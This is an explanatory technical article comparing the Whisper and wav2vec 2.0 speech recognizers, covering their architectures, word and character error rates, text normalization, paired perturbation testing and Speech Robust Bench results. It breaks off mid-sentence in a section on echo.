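# How Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 speech recognizers hold up under echo, reverberation, noise and distortion

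## The two recognizers and how their errors are counted

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts recorded speech into text. Dictation, captions and voice assistants depend on it, and the audio they receive is often poor because people talk in noisy bars and echoing kitchens, sit far from the microphone, or use microphones that distort. To measure how much these conditions reduce accuracy, researchers take clean recordings with known transcripts, alter them with software, for instance by adding an echo or crowd noise, and count the extra mistakes the recognizer makes. Each controlled change is called a perturbation.

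Two families of speech recognizer recur in these tests. Facebook AI, now part of Meta, published wav2vec 2.0 in 2020, and OpenAI released Whisper in 2022. Their designs differ at almost every stage, from how they process sound to how they produce text, and these differences explain many of the differences in how they fail. Suppose someone takes three seconds to say "send it to fifteen oak street". Both recognizers use audio with 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, so the recording is a list of 48,000 numbers.

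### Whisper: from spectrogram to text, one token at a time

Whisper works on windows of exactly 30 seconds, so the software pads a three-second recording with 27 seconds of silence. It then computes a log-mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment. A 25-millisecond window slides along the waveform in steps of 10 milliseconds, and each step fills one column of the table. For each column, the program measures the power in 80 bands (128 in the later large-v3 model), spaced roughly the way people hear pitch, and takes the logarithm. Thirty seconds give 3,000 columns, according to Mintlify's *log mel spectrogram*, a documentation page for the code. About 300 of them cover the original recording.

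The encoder, the half of the network that processes sound, next passes the columns through two small convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring columns (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022, *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*). The second layer moves two columns at a time, reducing 3,000 columns to 1,500 positions of 20 milliseconds each. A stack of transformer layers, the attention-based design behind most language models, then mixes information across all 1,500 positions. By the end, the vector for the middle of "fifteen" also carries information about the words on either side.

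The decoder turns these vectors into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It starts from a few control tokens that mark the beginning of a transcript, name the language, choose between transcription and translation, and switch timestamps on or off. From these and the encoder's output it computes a probability for every token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. In the simplest procedure, greedy decoding, the software takes the most probable token, say "send", adds it to the decoder's input and runs the decoder again to get "it". The loop stops when the most probable token is the one that marks the end. For audio $x$ and tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the probability of the whole transcript is

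$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(y_i \mid y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}, x)$$

Every factor depends on the text so far as well as on the sound, which is why Radford and colleagues call the decoder "an audio-conditional language model". If a passing lorry drowns out the middle of "fifteen", the preceding words and the street name that follows still suggest a number, and the output will most likely be a real word. Whisper can also produce fluent text that nobody spoke, because nothing ties the number of tokens to the length of the speech. In longer recordings, the transcript of one window can serve as context for the next, which helps with ambiguous sounds but can also spread an early mistake.

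OpenAI trained Whisper on about 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts. Of these, 117,000 hours were in 96 languages other than English, and another 125,000 paired foreign speech with English translations. Radford and colleagues call the supervision weak because nobody checked the transcripts one by one. They filtered out text that looked like the output of other recognizers, such as transcripts entirely in capitals, and manually inspected the sources on which an early model made the most errors. They kept some segments without speech and trained the model to output a special "no speech" token for them.

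Radford and colleagues trained the first Whisper models without artificial distortion, relying on the variety of the web recordings to supply noise, bad microphones and unfamiliar accents. The survey *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era* (2025) credits that variety for Whisper's tolerance of difficult sound, although size and language also matter. A later version, large-v2, was trained with SpecAugment, which blanks out random patches of the spectrogram.

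### wav2vec 2.0: from waveform to letters, frame by frame

wav2vec 2.0 has no spectrogram, no fixed window and no text decoder. The network that Facebook's researchers describe in *wav2vec 2.0* (2020) takes the 48,000 samples directly. Seven convolutional layers reduce them to one vector about every 20 milliseconds, each computed from 25 milliseconds of sound. These layers do the job of Whisper's frequency bands, except that training sets the filters and no formula fixes them in advance. The sentence becomes roughly 150 vectors, and a transformer mixes information across all of them, much as Whisper's encoder does.

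What sets the method apart is how that transformer learns. In a first stage, pre-training, it sees recordings without any transcripts. The training program hides about half of the vectors, in stretches that average 0.3 seconds, and the transformer has to identify what belongs in each gap. (The researchers call this masking. In acoustics the same word means something else, noise that covers speech sounds.) It does so by multiple choice. A separate component converts each original vector into an entry from a learned inventory of sound units. For every hidden position the program offers the true unit $q_t$ along with 100 decoys from elsewhere in the same recording, and it penalizes the network by

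$$-\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{q} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q)/\kappa)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the transformer's output at the gap, $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how closely two vectors point the same way, $\kappa$ is a constant, and the sum runs over the true unit and the decoys. The penalty is small when the output resembles the true unit more than it resembles any decoy. Since the decoys come from the same speaker in the same room, voice and room acoustics do little to distinguish them from the true unit, and the network has to use the speech itself. Meta AI's blog post *Wav2vec 2.0* compares this training to that of BERT, a language model that learns by filling in missing words.

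Pre-training produces a network that represents speech well and cannot spell. In a second stage, fine-tuning, engineers add an output layer and train the whole on recordings with transcripts, usually the 960 hours of LibriSpeech, a public set of English audiobook readings. For each 20-millisecond frame the new layer gives a score to every letter, to the apostrophe, to a word boundary and to a special "blank" symbol. The rule that turns these frames into text is connectionist temporal classification (CTC). It merges adjacent repeats and then deletes the blanks. With "_" for the blank, eleven frames covering the word "street" might read

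s s _ t r r e _ e e t

Merging repeats gives "s _ t r e _ e t", and deleting the blanks then gives "street". The blank between the two e's keeps them from being merged. If a burst of noise turned that one frame into another "e", the output would be "stret".

Many different frame sequences collapse to the same word, and CTC training adds them all up:

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{\pi \to y} \; \prod_{t} p_t(\pi_t \mid x)$$

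The sum covers every frame sequence $\pi$ that collapses to the text $y$, and $p_t$ is the output layer's probability for frame $t$. The main difference from Whisper's formula is that no factor depends on the letters already produced. Each frame does carry context, because the transformer has processed the whole utterance, but the output layer does not ensure that the letters form a word, so misspellings such as "fiftean" are to be expected from wav2vec 2.0. The text also cannot have more characters than there are frames, so 150 frames give at most 150 characters.

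Engineers can attach a separate language model that favors real words. *Wav2Vec2-Large-960h-Lv60 + Self-Training*, by Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, gives example code for one released model that takes the top-scoring symbol for each frame, without a language model.

### What happens to loudness

The software for each recognizer rescales the input before the network processes it, and the method matters for perturbation tests. Whisper's scaling takes three lines in the copy of OpenAI's audio code on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. The first line takes the base-10 logarithm of the power in each band. The second finds the largest value in the recording and sets a floor 8 below it, raising any lower value to that floor. The third adds 4 and divides by 4. Eight units of log power are 80 decibels, so any sound more than 80 decibels below the loudest moment is lost.

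Whisper's input carries the overall level of the recording, though in a compressed form. Multiplying a waveform by a gain $g$ adds $2\log_{10} g$ to every log-power value, which becomes $0.5\log_{10} g$ after the division by 4. Halving the amplitude therefore lowers the whole spectrogram by about 0.15, on a scale whose values span at most 2. A single loud sound can also remove detail from the speech. If a door slams 30 decibels above the strongest speech, the floor rises by 30 decibels, and the faintest detail of the speech is lost even in the seconds when the door is silent.

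For wav2vec 2.0 the researchers describe a simpler step, subtracting the mean $\mu$ of the waveform and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$:

$$x' = \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Any change of volume now cancels exactly, because $\sigma$ changes by the same factor as the speech. Added noise does not cancel, and noise with the same power as the speech doubles the variance, which reduces the speech component to about 71% of the amplitude it would have without noise.

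The researchers skipped this normalization for models pre-trained only on LibriSpeech. Two wav2vec 2.0 models can therefore respond differently to the same change in volume, unless the software running them normalizes the input anyway, as some libraries do.

### Word error rate and character error rate

Two measures dominate the field. To calculate the word error rate (WER), a program aligns the transcript with the words actually spoken, using the fewest possible edits, and counts substituted words $S$, deleted words $D$ and inserted words $I$. It divides the total by the number $N$ of words spoken:

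$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

The character error rate (CER) is the same calculation on characters, with spaces included. Waheed, Atwany and colleagues (2025) note in *On the Robust Approximation of ASR Metrics* that both measures need a correct transcript, which is scarce and expensive for speech recorded in uncontrolled conditions. This largely explains the appeal of perturbation tests. Adding crowd noise to an audiobook recording doesn't change its words, so the original transcript still applies.

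The example sentence has 6 words and 29 characters. Three faulty transcripts of it score as follows.

| Transcript | Word errors | WER | CER |
|---|---|---|---|
| send it to fiftean oak street | 1 substitution | 16.7% | 3.4% |
| send it to fifty oak street | 1 substitution | 16.7% | 10.3% |
| send it to fifteen oak street thank you for watching and see you next time | 9 insertions | 150% | 155.2% |

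"Fiftean" differs from "fifteen" by one letter, which gives a character error rate of 1/29. "Fifty" takes three edits, one changed letter and two missing ones, which gives 3/29. The word error rate is the same in both cases, but most readers would correct "fiftean" without noticing, while "fifty" gives the wrong house number.

Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, found the same problem on a larger scale. They tested recognizers on 300 workplace recordings full of file paths, phone numbers and other values that have to be exact. Whisper large-v3 and NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had a WER near 10%, but Whisper's transcripts preserved 87.31% of these values and Parakeet's preserved 78.81%.

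The last row of the table exceeds 100% because the denominator counts only the words spoken, and a recognizer can insert any number of others. This also happens in practice. In June 2026 results on Hugging Face's *Open Danish ASR Leaderboard*, Whisper tiny averaged 145.71% WER over five sets of Danish recordings and Whisper base averaged 122.14%. Whisper base's average was above 100% because of one set, on which it scored 276.28%. It scored between 64% and 100% on the other four. Because WER has no upper limit, one very high score can raise the average well above the scores on the other sets.

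Differences in style also count as errors unless someone removes them first. Whisper tends to produce punctuated, capitalized text, so it might render the example as "Send it to 15 Oak Street." Compared word for word with the lower-case original, this correct transcript has four errors in six words, a WER of 66.7%. Text normalization prevents this by removing capitalization and punctuation and standardizing spellings and numbers before the count. Radford and colleagues report that their normalizer cut WER by up to 50 percent on several datasets. They also warn that it may suit Whisper's style better than that of other recognizers, because they developed its rules by looking for places where the plain count treated Whisper unfairly.

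Normalization can even reverse a comparison. Once "fifteen" becomes "15", the reference sentence has 24 characters. "Fifty" becomes "50", which is two edits away and gives a CER of 8.3%. "Fiftean" is not a number, so it stays unchanged, which is seven edits away and gives a CER of 29.2%. The harmless misspelling now looks much worse than the wrong address, while the WER of both remains 16.7%. Character error rates from studies with different normalizers are therefore hard to compare, and the rules are worth checking before reading much into a small gap.

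### The checkpoints that recur

A checkpoint is one released, trained version of a model. Radford and colleagues describe five sizes of Whisper, from 39 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to 1,550 million. Both Whisper and wav2vec 2.0 have models called "base" and "large", but the names mean different things in each family.

| Checkpoint | Transformer layers | Training audio |
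|---|---|---|
| Whisper tiny | 4 encoder, 4 decoder | 680,000 hours of web audio with transcripts |
| Whisper base | 6 encoder, 6 decoder | the same |
| Whisper small | 12 encoder, 12 decoder | the same |
| Whisper medium | 24 encoder, 24 decoder | the same |
| Whisper large, large-v2 | 32 encoder, 32 decoder | the same; v2 trained for 2.5 times as many passes |
| Whisper large-v3 | 32 encoder, 32 decoder | a larger web collection |
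| wav2vec 2.0 base | 12 | 960 hours of LibriSpeech, first without and then with transcripts |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 24 | the same |
| wav2vec 2.0 large LV-60k | 24 | Libri-Light without transcripts, then LibriSpeech with them |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 24 | as LV-60k, plus self-training |
| wav2vec 2.0 large "robust" | 24 | several collections without transcripts, then LibriSpeech with them |

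Libri-Light is a much bigger collection of audiobook recordings. PyTorch's documentation for one of these checkpoints, *WAV2VEC2_ASR_LARGE_LV60K_960H*, lists 60,000 hours, while the original wav2vec 2.0 paper lists 53,000. In self-training, an existing recognizer transcribes the untranscribed speech, and the model then learns from those transcripts as well. The "robust" checkpoint goes with *Robust wav2vec 2.0* (April 2021), which examines what happens when the pre-training and test audio come from different sources. Its full name on Codesota's results page, *Wav2vec2-large-robust-ft-libri-960h*, shows that it too was fine-tuned on 960 hours of LibriSpeech.

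Published error rates for the same checkpoint can differ widely between sources. Hugging Face's *wav2vec2 large 960h* gives 2.8% WER on LibriSpeech's "clean" test recordings and 6.3% on the harder "other" set. Baevski and colleagues report 1.9% and 3.9% for the self-trained checkpoint, but the Open ASR Leaderboard, a public comparison also run by Hugging Face, lists it at 11.13% and 12.42% on the same two sets. The lower figures do not come from using a language model, because the code behind them only takes the top symbol for each frame. The gap could come from batching, padding or text normalization. Nine points on clean audio is as large as the effect of many perturbations, so a baseline from one source cannot be compared with a score on perturbed audio from another.

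By the leaderboard's scoring, the self-trained checkpoint does far worse away from audiobooks, with error rates of 36.77% on meeting recordings and 31.68% on company earnings calls. Its mean over all the leaderboard's sets is 21.27%, compared with 26.77% for the large checkpoint. These averages depend on which recordings the leaderboard includes, and that list keeps changing. Bezzam (2026), in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*, announced the latest accents in November.

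As of 27 March 2026, *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) listed Whisper large-v3 with an average word error rate (WER) of 7.44% on short English recordings. The best open model, Cohere Labs Transcribe, averaged 5.42%, but 32% of the open models still used an encoder of Whisper's kind. The best model with a wav2vec 2.0 encoder, Meta's Omnilingual ASR LLM 7B v2, averaged 8.14% and ranked 53rd. It uses a transformer decoder instead of the CTC layer and covers more than 1,600 languages.

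## How a perturbation test is built and scored

To score a perturbation, the tester runs the recognizer on the clean recordings and on their altered copies, and subtracts one word error rate from the other. The difference is the WER degradation:

$$\mathrm{WERD} = \mathrm{WER}(X_s) - \mathrm{WER}(X)$$

Here $X$ is the set of clean recordings and $X_s$ is the same set under perturbation $s$. If bar noise makes a recognizer transcribe "fifteen" as "fifty" in "send it to fifteen oak street", the WER on that sentence rises from 0 to 16.7%, a degradation of 16.7 percentage points. Choices made before the subtraction can shift the result by several points and sometimes change which recognizer scores better.

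### From clean speech to a score

Most English tests begin with LibriSpeech's "clean" test recordings, which contain 2,620 utterances (short stretches of speech by one person) from 40 speakers, about 5.4 hours of audio. *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2025) adds professional recordings of TED talks because LibriSpeech's audiobooks offer a limited range of words and sounds.

The tester then alters each recording at a chosen severity. For added noise, the severity is the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), and the program reaches it by scaling the noise $n$ before adding it to the speech $x$:

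$$y = x + g\,n, \qquad g = \sqrt{\frac{P_x}{P_n \cdot 10^{\mathrm{SNR}/10}}}$$

$P_x$ and $P_n$ are the average power of the speech and of the noise. At 20 dB the noise has a hundredth of the speech's power, at 10 dB a tenth, and at 0 dB the same power.

The formula doesn't specify whether $P_x$ includes the pauses. *FFASR* (Saini, Bezzam and colleagues, 2026), a test of speech recorded at a distance, calculates it only from the moments when the talker is speaking. If a talker is silent for half of a recording, the average power over the whole file is half the power during speech, so a file that measures 10 dB with the pauses included measures 13 dB without them. Two studies can therefore both report "10 dB" but use different amounts of noise.

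Adding reverberation to a recording makes it longer, because the sound lingers after the last word, and usually changes its loudness. Whisper and some versions of wav2vec 2.0 are sensitive to loudness, so a reverberation test that doesn't correct for this partly measures the effect of loudness. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) cuts each altered clip to the length of the original and rescales it to the original energy. It uses noise at 20, 10, 5 and 0 dB, and recorded room responses in three bands of reverberation time, from 0.2–0.4 seconds up to 0.85–1.3 seconds. Testing several levels is more useful than testing one, because errors often stay low at the mildest levels and then climb quickly.

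Many perturbations involve random choices, such as which noise clip or room goes with which sentence. If the software makes these choices afresh on every run, each recognizer is tested on different audio. In *speech aug*, a set of altered recordings on Hugging Face, huwenjie333 explains that a gap of a point or two in WER could then come from the random choices alone. The set therefore contains one altered copy of each recording, and every recognizer gets identical files. However, the scores apply to a single draw of noise clips and settings, and another draw might give slightly different scores.

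Finally, the recognizer transcribes both copies with the same software and settings, since clean scores from different sources can disagree by several points.

### Why the same utterance must appear in both conditions

Some recordings are harder to transcribe than others even without any perturbation. In the tests by Shah and colleagues, wav2vec 2.0 large had an error rate of 3.0% on clean LibriSpeech audiobooks and 16.5% on clean TED talks. A comparison of clean audiobooks with noisy TED talks would therefore include a gap of 13.5 percentage points that the noise did not cause. Using the same utterances in both conditions removes this problem, because the words, the voice and the original microphone stay the same.

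Saini and colleagues built their test around this principle. They recorded 15 people reading sentences in an echo-free chamber, then placed the same recordings in simulated rooms, keeping the talkers and the random choices of noise the same across conditions. Thirteen of the 15 are not native speakers of English. Accent still affects the error rates, but it affects clean and far-field scores alike, and each recognizer is compared with its own clean score.

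Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. *RIR-Mega-Speech* (Goswami, 2026) ran Whisper small on 1,500 LibriSpeech utterances and on reverberant copies of them. WER rose from 5.20% on the clean recordings to 7.70% on the reverberant ones, a degradation of 2.50 points.

Goswami used a bootstrap to find out how much these numbers depend on which utterances were in the set. The program draws 1,500 utterances at random from the 1,500, putting each back after drawing it, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the result for the new set, repeats the process 2,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The range was 4.69 to 5.78% for clean speech and 7.04 to 8.35% for reverberant speech. For the degradation, Goswami resampled the difference within each utterance, and the range was 2.06 to 2.98 percentage points.

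That last range extends about 0.46 points either side of the estimate. If the clean and reverberant scores had come from two unrelated sets of utterances, their separate ranges would combine to about 0.85 points either side, and matching the paired test's precision would take more than three times as many utterances in each condition. Pairing is more precise because a hard sentence tends to be hard in both copies, and subtracting one copy's score from the other removes that shared difficulty from the estimate.

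Overlapping ranges do not show that two recognizers perform equally well, or that two conditions give equal results. *Evaluating Tibetan Speech Recognition Across Dialects and Adaptation Regimes* (2026) warns against this inference and recommends resampling the paired difference directly. In Goswami's study, for example, Whisper small had a WER of 8.00% on a subset of 500 utterances after a change to the loudness of the reverberant files, with a range of 6.57 to 9.58%. Goswami compared this with the 7.70% for all 1,500 utterances and took the overlap as a sign that loudness mattered little. That may be right, but comparing the same 500 utterances before and after the change would have tested it much better.

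The ordinary bootstrap also treats utterances as independent, although one person's utterances tend to go wrong in similar ways. *Statistical Testing on ASR Performance via Blockwise Bootstrap* (2019) describes resampling whole blocks instead, such as all the utterances of one speaker. This matters for LibriSpeech, whose 2,620 clean test utterances come from only 40 people. A narrow range from an utterance-level bootstrap shows that more sentences from these 40 readers would probably give the same result, but it is much weaker evidence about other readers.

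Pairing is sometimes only partial. When Saini and colleagues had the talker walk through the room, the changing distance to the microphone altered the SNR, which moved some utterances into a different noise band. They matched the static and moving recordings by band instead of one by one, so they report the effect of movement only as an average trend.

### Averaging over utterances

A test set contains hundreds or thousands of utterances, and there are two common ways to combine them. With $e_i$ errors in utterance $i$ and $N_i$ words spoken, the pooled WER and the per-utterance average are

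$$\mathrm{WER}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i e_i}{\sum_i N_i}, \qquad \mathrm{WER}_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{e_i}{N_i}$$

If a 2-word utterance and a 20-word utterance each contain one error, their error rates are 50% and 5%, so the per-utterance average is 27.5%. The pooled rate is 2 errors in 22 words, or 9.1%. The two methods also give different measures of degradation. If noise causes one more error in the 2-word utterance and none in the other, the average rises by 25 points and the pooled rate by 4.5.

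Pooling is the standard definition in *Word Error Rate Definitions and Algorithms for Long-Form Multi-talker Speech Recognition* (2025), and Shah and colleagues also use it. Pooling gives the share of all words that went wrong, which suits long dictation. The per-utterance average gives short utterances as much weight as long ones, which may suit voice commands better. Both are legitimate, but comparing a pooled rate with a per-utterance average means very little.

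The gap can be large on real speech because short utterances are usually harder. *Speech Emotion Recognition with ASR Integration* (2026) reports that wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 46.4% on utterances of up to ten words and 25.0% on the longest ones in IEMOCAP, a set of emotional conversations. The utterances of up to ten words made up 59.6% of the set. Weighting the four length groups by their number of utterances gives an average WER near 40%. If typical lengths in the groups were 5, 15, 25 and 40 words, the pooled WER would be about 33%.

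Occasionally a published "WER" seems to be a different metric. *Whisper-RIR-Mega* (Goswami, 2026) reports a WER of 35.88% for Whisper small on clean LibriSpeech, while the same researcher's other test found 5.20% for the same model. The paper also reports a character error rate of only 2.05%, which is hard to reconcile with more than a third of the words being wrong. Every wrong word contains at least one wrong character, and English words average five or six characters including the space, so the character error rate should be at least 6%.

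All ten WER values in that study are also whole multiples of 1/1,600, and the test set has 1,600 utterances. The program most likely counted utterances with at least one mistake. If so, the degradations, from 2.31 points for Whisper large-v3 to 15.50 for Whisper tiny, measure the increase in the percentage of utterances with a mistake and can't be compared with word error rates elsewhere.

An average can also hide a few utterances with very high error rates. In *Back to Basics*, Tay, Ma and colleagues (2026) increased the reverberation in clips for Qwen2-Audio, a recognizer from Alibaba, and measured both the pooled WER and the 90th percentile, the error rate that the worst tenth of utterances exceed. The pooled WER rose gradually, and the 90th percentile rose faster.

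### Absolute and relative degradation

The subtraction gives the absolute degradation, in points. Many studies also report the relative degradation, which is the increase divided by the clean error rate. In Goswami's paired test, the absolute degradation was 2.50 points and the relative degradation was 48%.

The two can support opposite conclusions. Tay and colleagues added reverberation to two kinds of English recordings and averaged the results of seven recognizers:

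| Recordings | Clean WER | WER with reverberation | Absolute degradation | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | 19.9% | 31.9% | 12.0 points | 60% |
| Read speech | 4.1% | 9.5% | 5.3 points | 129% |

Reverberation did more than twice as much damage to conversation as to read speech by the absolute measure, but less than half as much by the relative measure.

Relative degradation is especially unstable when the clean error rate is close to zero. Shah and colleagues found that, on LibriSpeech, echo and room acoustics added 14.4 points to the error rate of the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 checkpoint and 14.5 points to that of Whisper base. Because the clean error rates were 1.8% and 5.9%, the relative degradations are 800% and about 250%. The wav2vec 2.0 checkpoint looks about three times as fragile by this measure, yet it still transcribed the altered recordings more accurately,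 with an error rate of 16.2% against 20.4%. The absolute increase is closer to what a user would notice, which is how many more words per hundred need correcting, and it should come with the clean error rate.

### Text normalization

Removing style differences before counting errors can change the word error rate (WER) more than many perturbations do. *Measuring the Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition Solutions* (2024) reports an average WER of 21.83% for raw transcripts. Ignoring capitals and punctuation lowered it to 11.29%, and the fuller rules of Whisper's normalizer, with additions for German, lowered it to 10.16%.

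Numbers cause much of the remaining trouble. In *The Hidden Cost of Digits*, Kacprzak and Fraś (2026) ran pairs of sentences with the same meaning through Whisper's English normalizer. It turned "It's twelve twenty-five" into "it is 1225" and "It's 12:25" into "it is 12 25", a mismatch that counted as a 66% error rate. A perfect transcript of a list of spoken numbers had an error rate of 500%.

Kacprzak and Fraś also found that number handling can reverse a comparison. On English recordings from the European Parliament, with references that spell numbers out, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 8.46% without a prompt and 8.38% with a prompt that encouraged it to write numbers as words. After they normalized the numbers in both the references and the transcripts, the WER was 7.87% without the prompt and 8.36% with it. The prompt had made the transcripts slightly less accurate but closer to the references'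 number format.

*Analyzing and Fine-Tuning Whisper Models for Multilingual Pilot Speech Transcription* (2025) reports a similar reversal on cockpit recordings. Whisper large had a lower WER than the faster "turbo" version without normalization (68.5% vs. 70.2%), but a higher one with Whisper's English normalizer (52.1% vs. 48.9%). Other adjustments don't affect rankings. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026), extra rules written for that set of calls lowered WER by about 0.8 to 1.1 points for every model.

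Radford and colleagues tested whether their normalizer favors Whisper by comparing it with one from an independent project, FairSpeech. The two had similar effects on most sets of recordings. On three sets with many contractions or numbers, their normalizer lowered Whisper's error rates significantly more than those of other models. *What is lost in Normalization?* (2024) explains that Whisper's normalizer for languages other than English deletes the vowel signs of Hindi, Bengali and Tamil along with the punctuation. Different words can then look identical, which makes a recognizer seem better than it is.

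A paired test partly protects against this. If style differences add 2 points to the WER of both a clean recording and its noisy copy, they cancel in the subtraction. A true rise from 5% to 10% is then measured as a rise from 7% to 12%, so the absolute degradation is still 5 points, but the relative degradation falls from 100% to 71%.

Even the absolute increase in word error rate can understate the degradation, because a word already counted as wrong in the clean transcript is not counted again when noise makes it worse. If the reference has "fifteen" and Whisper writes "15" for the clean recording, that counts as one error. If noise then makes it write "50", the count is still one, so a mistake that could change an address adds nothing to the measured degradation.

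### Speech Robust Bench

The broadest of these tests is Speech Robust Bench, which Shah and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. It has 114 perturbations, counting each severity separately, so 25 kinds of alteration at four severities each would account for 100 of them. They published most of the altered recordings so that others can test new recognizers on the same files. They sort the English material into nine categories, excluding noise designed to fool a recognizer.

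| Category | Contents | Comparison with clean speech |
|---|---|---|
| Environmental noise | Recorded everyday sounds, music and background talk | Same recordings |
| White noise | Random hiss | Same recordings |
| Room acoustics | Simulated rooms with average reverberation times from 0.27 to 1.33 s, measured room responses, echoes with delays from 125 to 1,000 ms | Same recordings |
| Special effects | Speed and tempo up to 2 times faster or slower, pitch shifts up to an octave, bass, treble, chorus and similar effects | Same recordings |
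| Audio processing | Amplification by 10 to 40 times, filtering, lower sampling rates | Same recordings |
| Synthetic speech | Computer voices reading the same transcripts | Same words, different voices |
| Accented speech | 640 clips from the public collection Common Voice | Different recordings |
| Social gatherings, close microphone | Meetings (AMI) and dinner parties (CHiME-6) | Different recordings |
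| Social gatherings, room microphone | The same events from a distance | Different recordings |

The last three categories do not use the paired design. Their "degradation" is the WER on a different kind of recording, such as a dinner party, minus the WER on LibriSpeech audiobooks, so it combines the effects of the microphone, voices, vocabulary and interruptions between speakers.

The noise levels are also uncertain, because the main text lists SNRs of 10, 20, 30 and 40 dB while the appendix lists 30, 20, 10 and 0 dB. Since 0 dB is far harder than 40 dB, it is safest to use the noise scores only to compare recognizers within this benchmark.

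#### Dividing by difficulty

Shah and colleagues don't simply average the degradations, because the harshest conditions would then dominate the result. They divide each degradation by an estimate of how badly the perturbation damaged the sound, and call the result normalized WER degradation (NWERD). The estimate comes from two programs that predict how people would rate the quality of a recording. DNSMOS is a neural network that listens to the recording by itself. PESQ uses signal processing to compare the recording with its clean original, so it is available only where one exists. Shah and colleagues flip the sign of both ratings so that higher means worse, and rescale them to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 25. The published results fit the formula

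$$\mathrm{NWERD} = \frac{\mathrm{WERD}}{d/100}$$

where $d$ is the difficulty score, the average of the two ratings or DNSMOS alone. A condition with a score of 50 has its degradation doubled, while one with a score of 100 keeps it unchanged.

The effect is easiest to see with Whisper large-v2 on the categories of real recordings. The raw figures come from a table in the appendix. They appear there under a heading for normalized values, but they match the raw values elsewhere in the paper.

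| Recordings | Raw degradation (points) | Difficulty score | After division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accented speech | 3.7 | 33.1 | 11.2 |
| Meetings, close microphone | 15.9 | 37.3 | 42.6 |
| Dinner parties, close microphone | 21.6 | 80.1 | 27.0 |
| Dinner parties, room microphone | 48.6 | 102.2 | 47.6 |

Whisper made more extra errors at dinner parties than in meetings, but after the division the meeting score is much worse. The division also triples the accent score. DNSMOS rates sound quality, which an unfamiliar accent in a quiet room doesn't reduce, so it barely reflects what makes those clips hard.

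The division can also change which kind of perturbation appears most harmful. Before division, white noise degraded the self-trained wav2vec 2.0 checkpoint by 18.2 points and room acoustics by 16.6, averaged over LibriSpeech and the TED talks. After division, the scores are 17.6 for white noise and 26.3 for room acoustics. The order also reverses for plain wav2vec 2.0 large.

Some of the difficulty scores are odd. Echoes delayed by 125 milliseconds score 54.9 and those delayed by a full second score 51.4, which would mean that the longest delay does the least damage. White noise at 0 dB scores 82.7, below the 91.7 at 10 dB, although it is ten times as powerful. The 0 dB recordings are worse by DNSMOS, as expected, but better by PESQ. The benchmark therefore inflates the errors at 0 dB slightly more than those at 10 dB, the opposite of what was intended.

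#### The English results

These scores are normalized for difficulty, and lower values mean less degradation. They are not percentage points, so a score of 4.5 does not mean 4.5 extra errors per hundred words.

| Checkpoint | Environmental noise | White noise | Room acoustics | Special effects | Mean of all nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 3.1 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 13.0 |
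| Whisper medium | 2.8 | 3.3 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 15.4 |
| Whisper base | 8.7 | 9.6 | 17.9 | 22.5 | 33.6 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large, self-trained | 13.1 | 17.6 | 26.3 | 20.3 | 33.5 |
| wav2vec 2.0 large | 19.0 | 26.0 | 37.3 | 24.1 | 42.4 |

WER on clean speech is a poor predictor of these differences. The self-trained wav2vec 2.0 checkpoint had the lowest clean WER of the five, 7.7% against 8.0% for Whisper large-v2, but its room-acoustics score is almost six times as high. On LibriSpeech, room acoustics raised WER by 3.0 percentage points for Whisper large-v2, 14.5 for Whisper base, 14.4 for self-trained wav2vec 2.0 and 21.8 for plain wav2vec 2.0 large.

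Whisper base and self-trained wav2vec 2.0 have nearly the same overall mean, 33.6 and 33.5, but the comparison depends on which categories are averaged. Without the three unpaired categories, the means are 5.1 for Whisper large-v2, 20.5 for self-trained wav2vec 2.0, 26.7 for Whisper base and 27.3 for plain wav2vec 2.0 large. Whisper base is then clearly worse than the self-trained checkpoint, mostly because it scores 88.8 on audio processing, where the self-trained checkpoint scores 30.7. If audio processing is also left out, Whisper base is ahead, with 14.3 against 18.5. Saini and colleagues likewise say that a different choice of conditions would generally change the order of their own leaderboard, whose main ranking averages four of nine conditions.

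On any of these averages, Whisper base is much closer to the large wav2vec 2.0 models than to Whisper large-v2, even though the two Whisper models share a design and training data. On room acoustics, Whisper base scores four times as high as Whisper large-v2, a wider gap than separates it from either wav2vec 2.0 model. The claim that Whisper is robust therefore applies only to its larger checkpoints.

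## Echo and reverberation

Speech Robust Bench puts echo and room reverberation in one category, but they affect a recording differently. An echo is one or a few delayed copies of the speech, such as a caller's own voice coming back over a conference line. Reverberation consists of the thousands of overlapping reflections that an ordinary room adds, which arrive too close together to hear separately and die away over a fraction of a second.

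### Echo

A single echo takes one line of arithmetic:

$$y[n] = x[n] + a\,x[n-D]$$

Here $x$ is the clean recording, $D$ is the delay in samples and $a$ is the strength of the copy. At 16,000 samples per second, a delay of 1 millisecond is 16 samples and a delay of 200 milliseconds is 3,200. Both recognizers measure sound in 25-millisecond windows, so the effect of the echo depends on whether the delay is much shorter or much longer than a window.

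With a short delay, the copy overlaps the same speech sound. At some frequencies it is in step with the original and adds to it, and at others it is half a cycle behind and partly cancels it. For a delay of $\tau$ seconds, the echo multiplies the amplitude at frequency $f$ by

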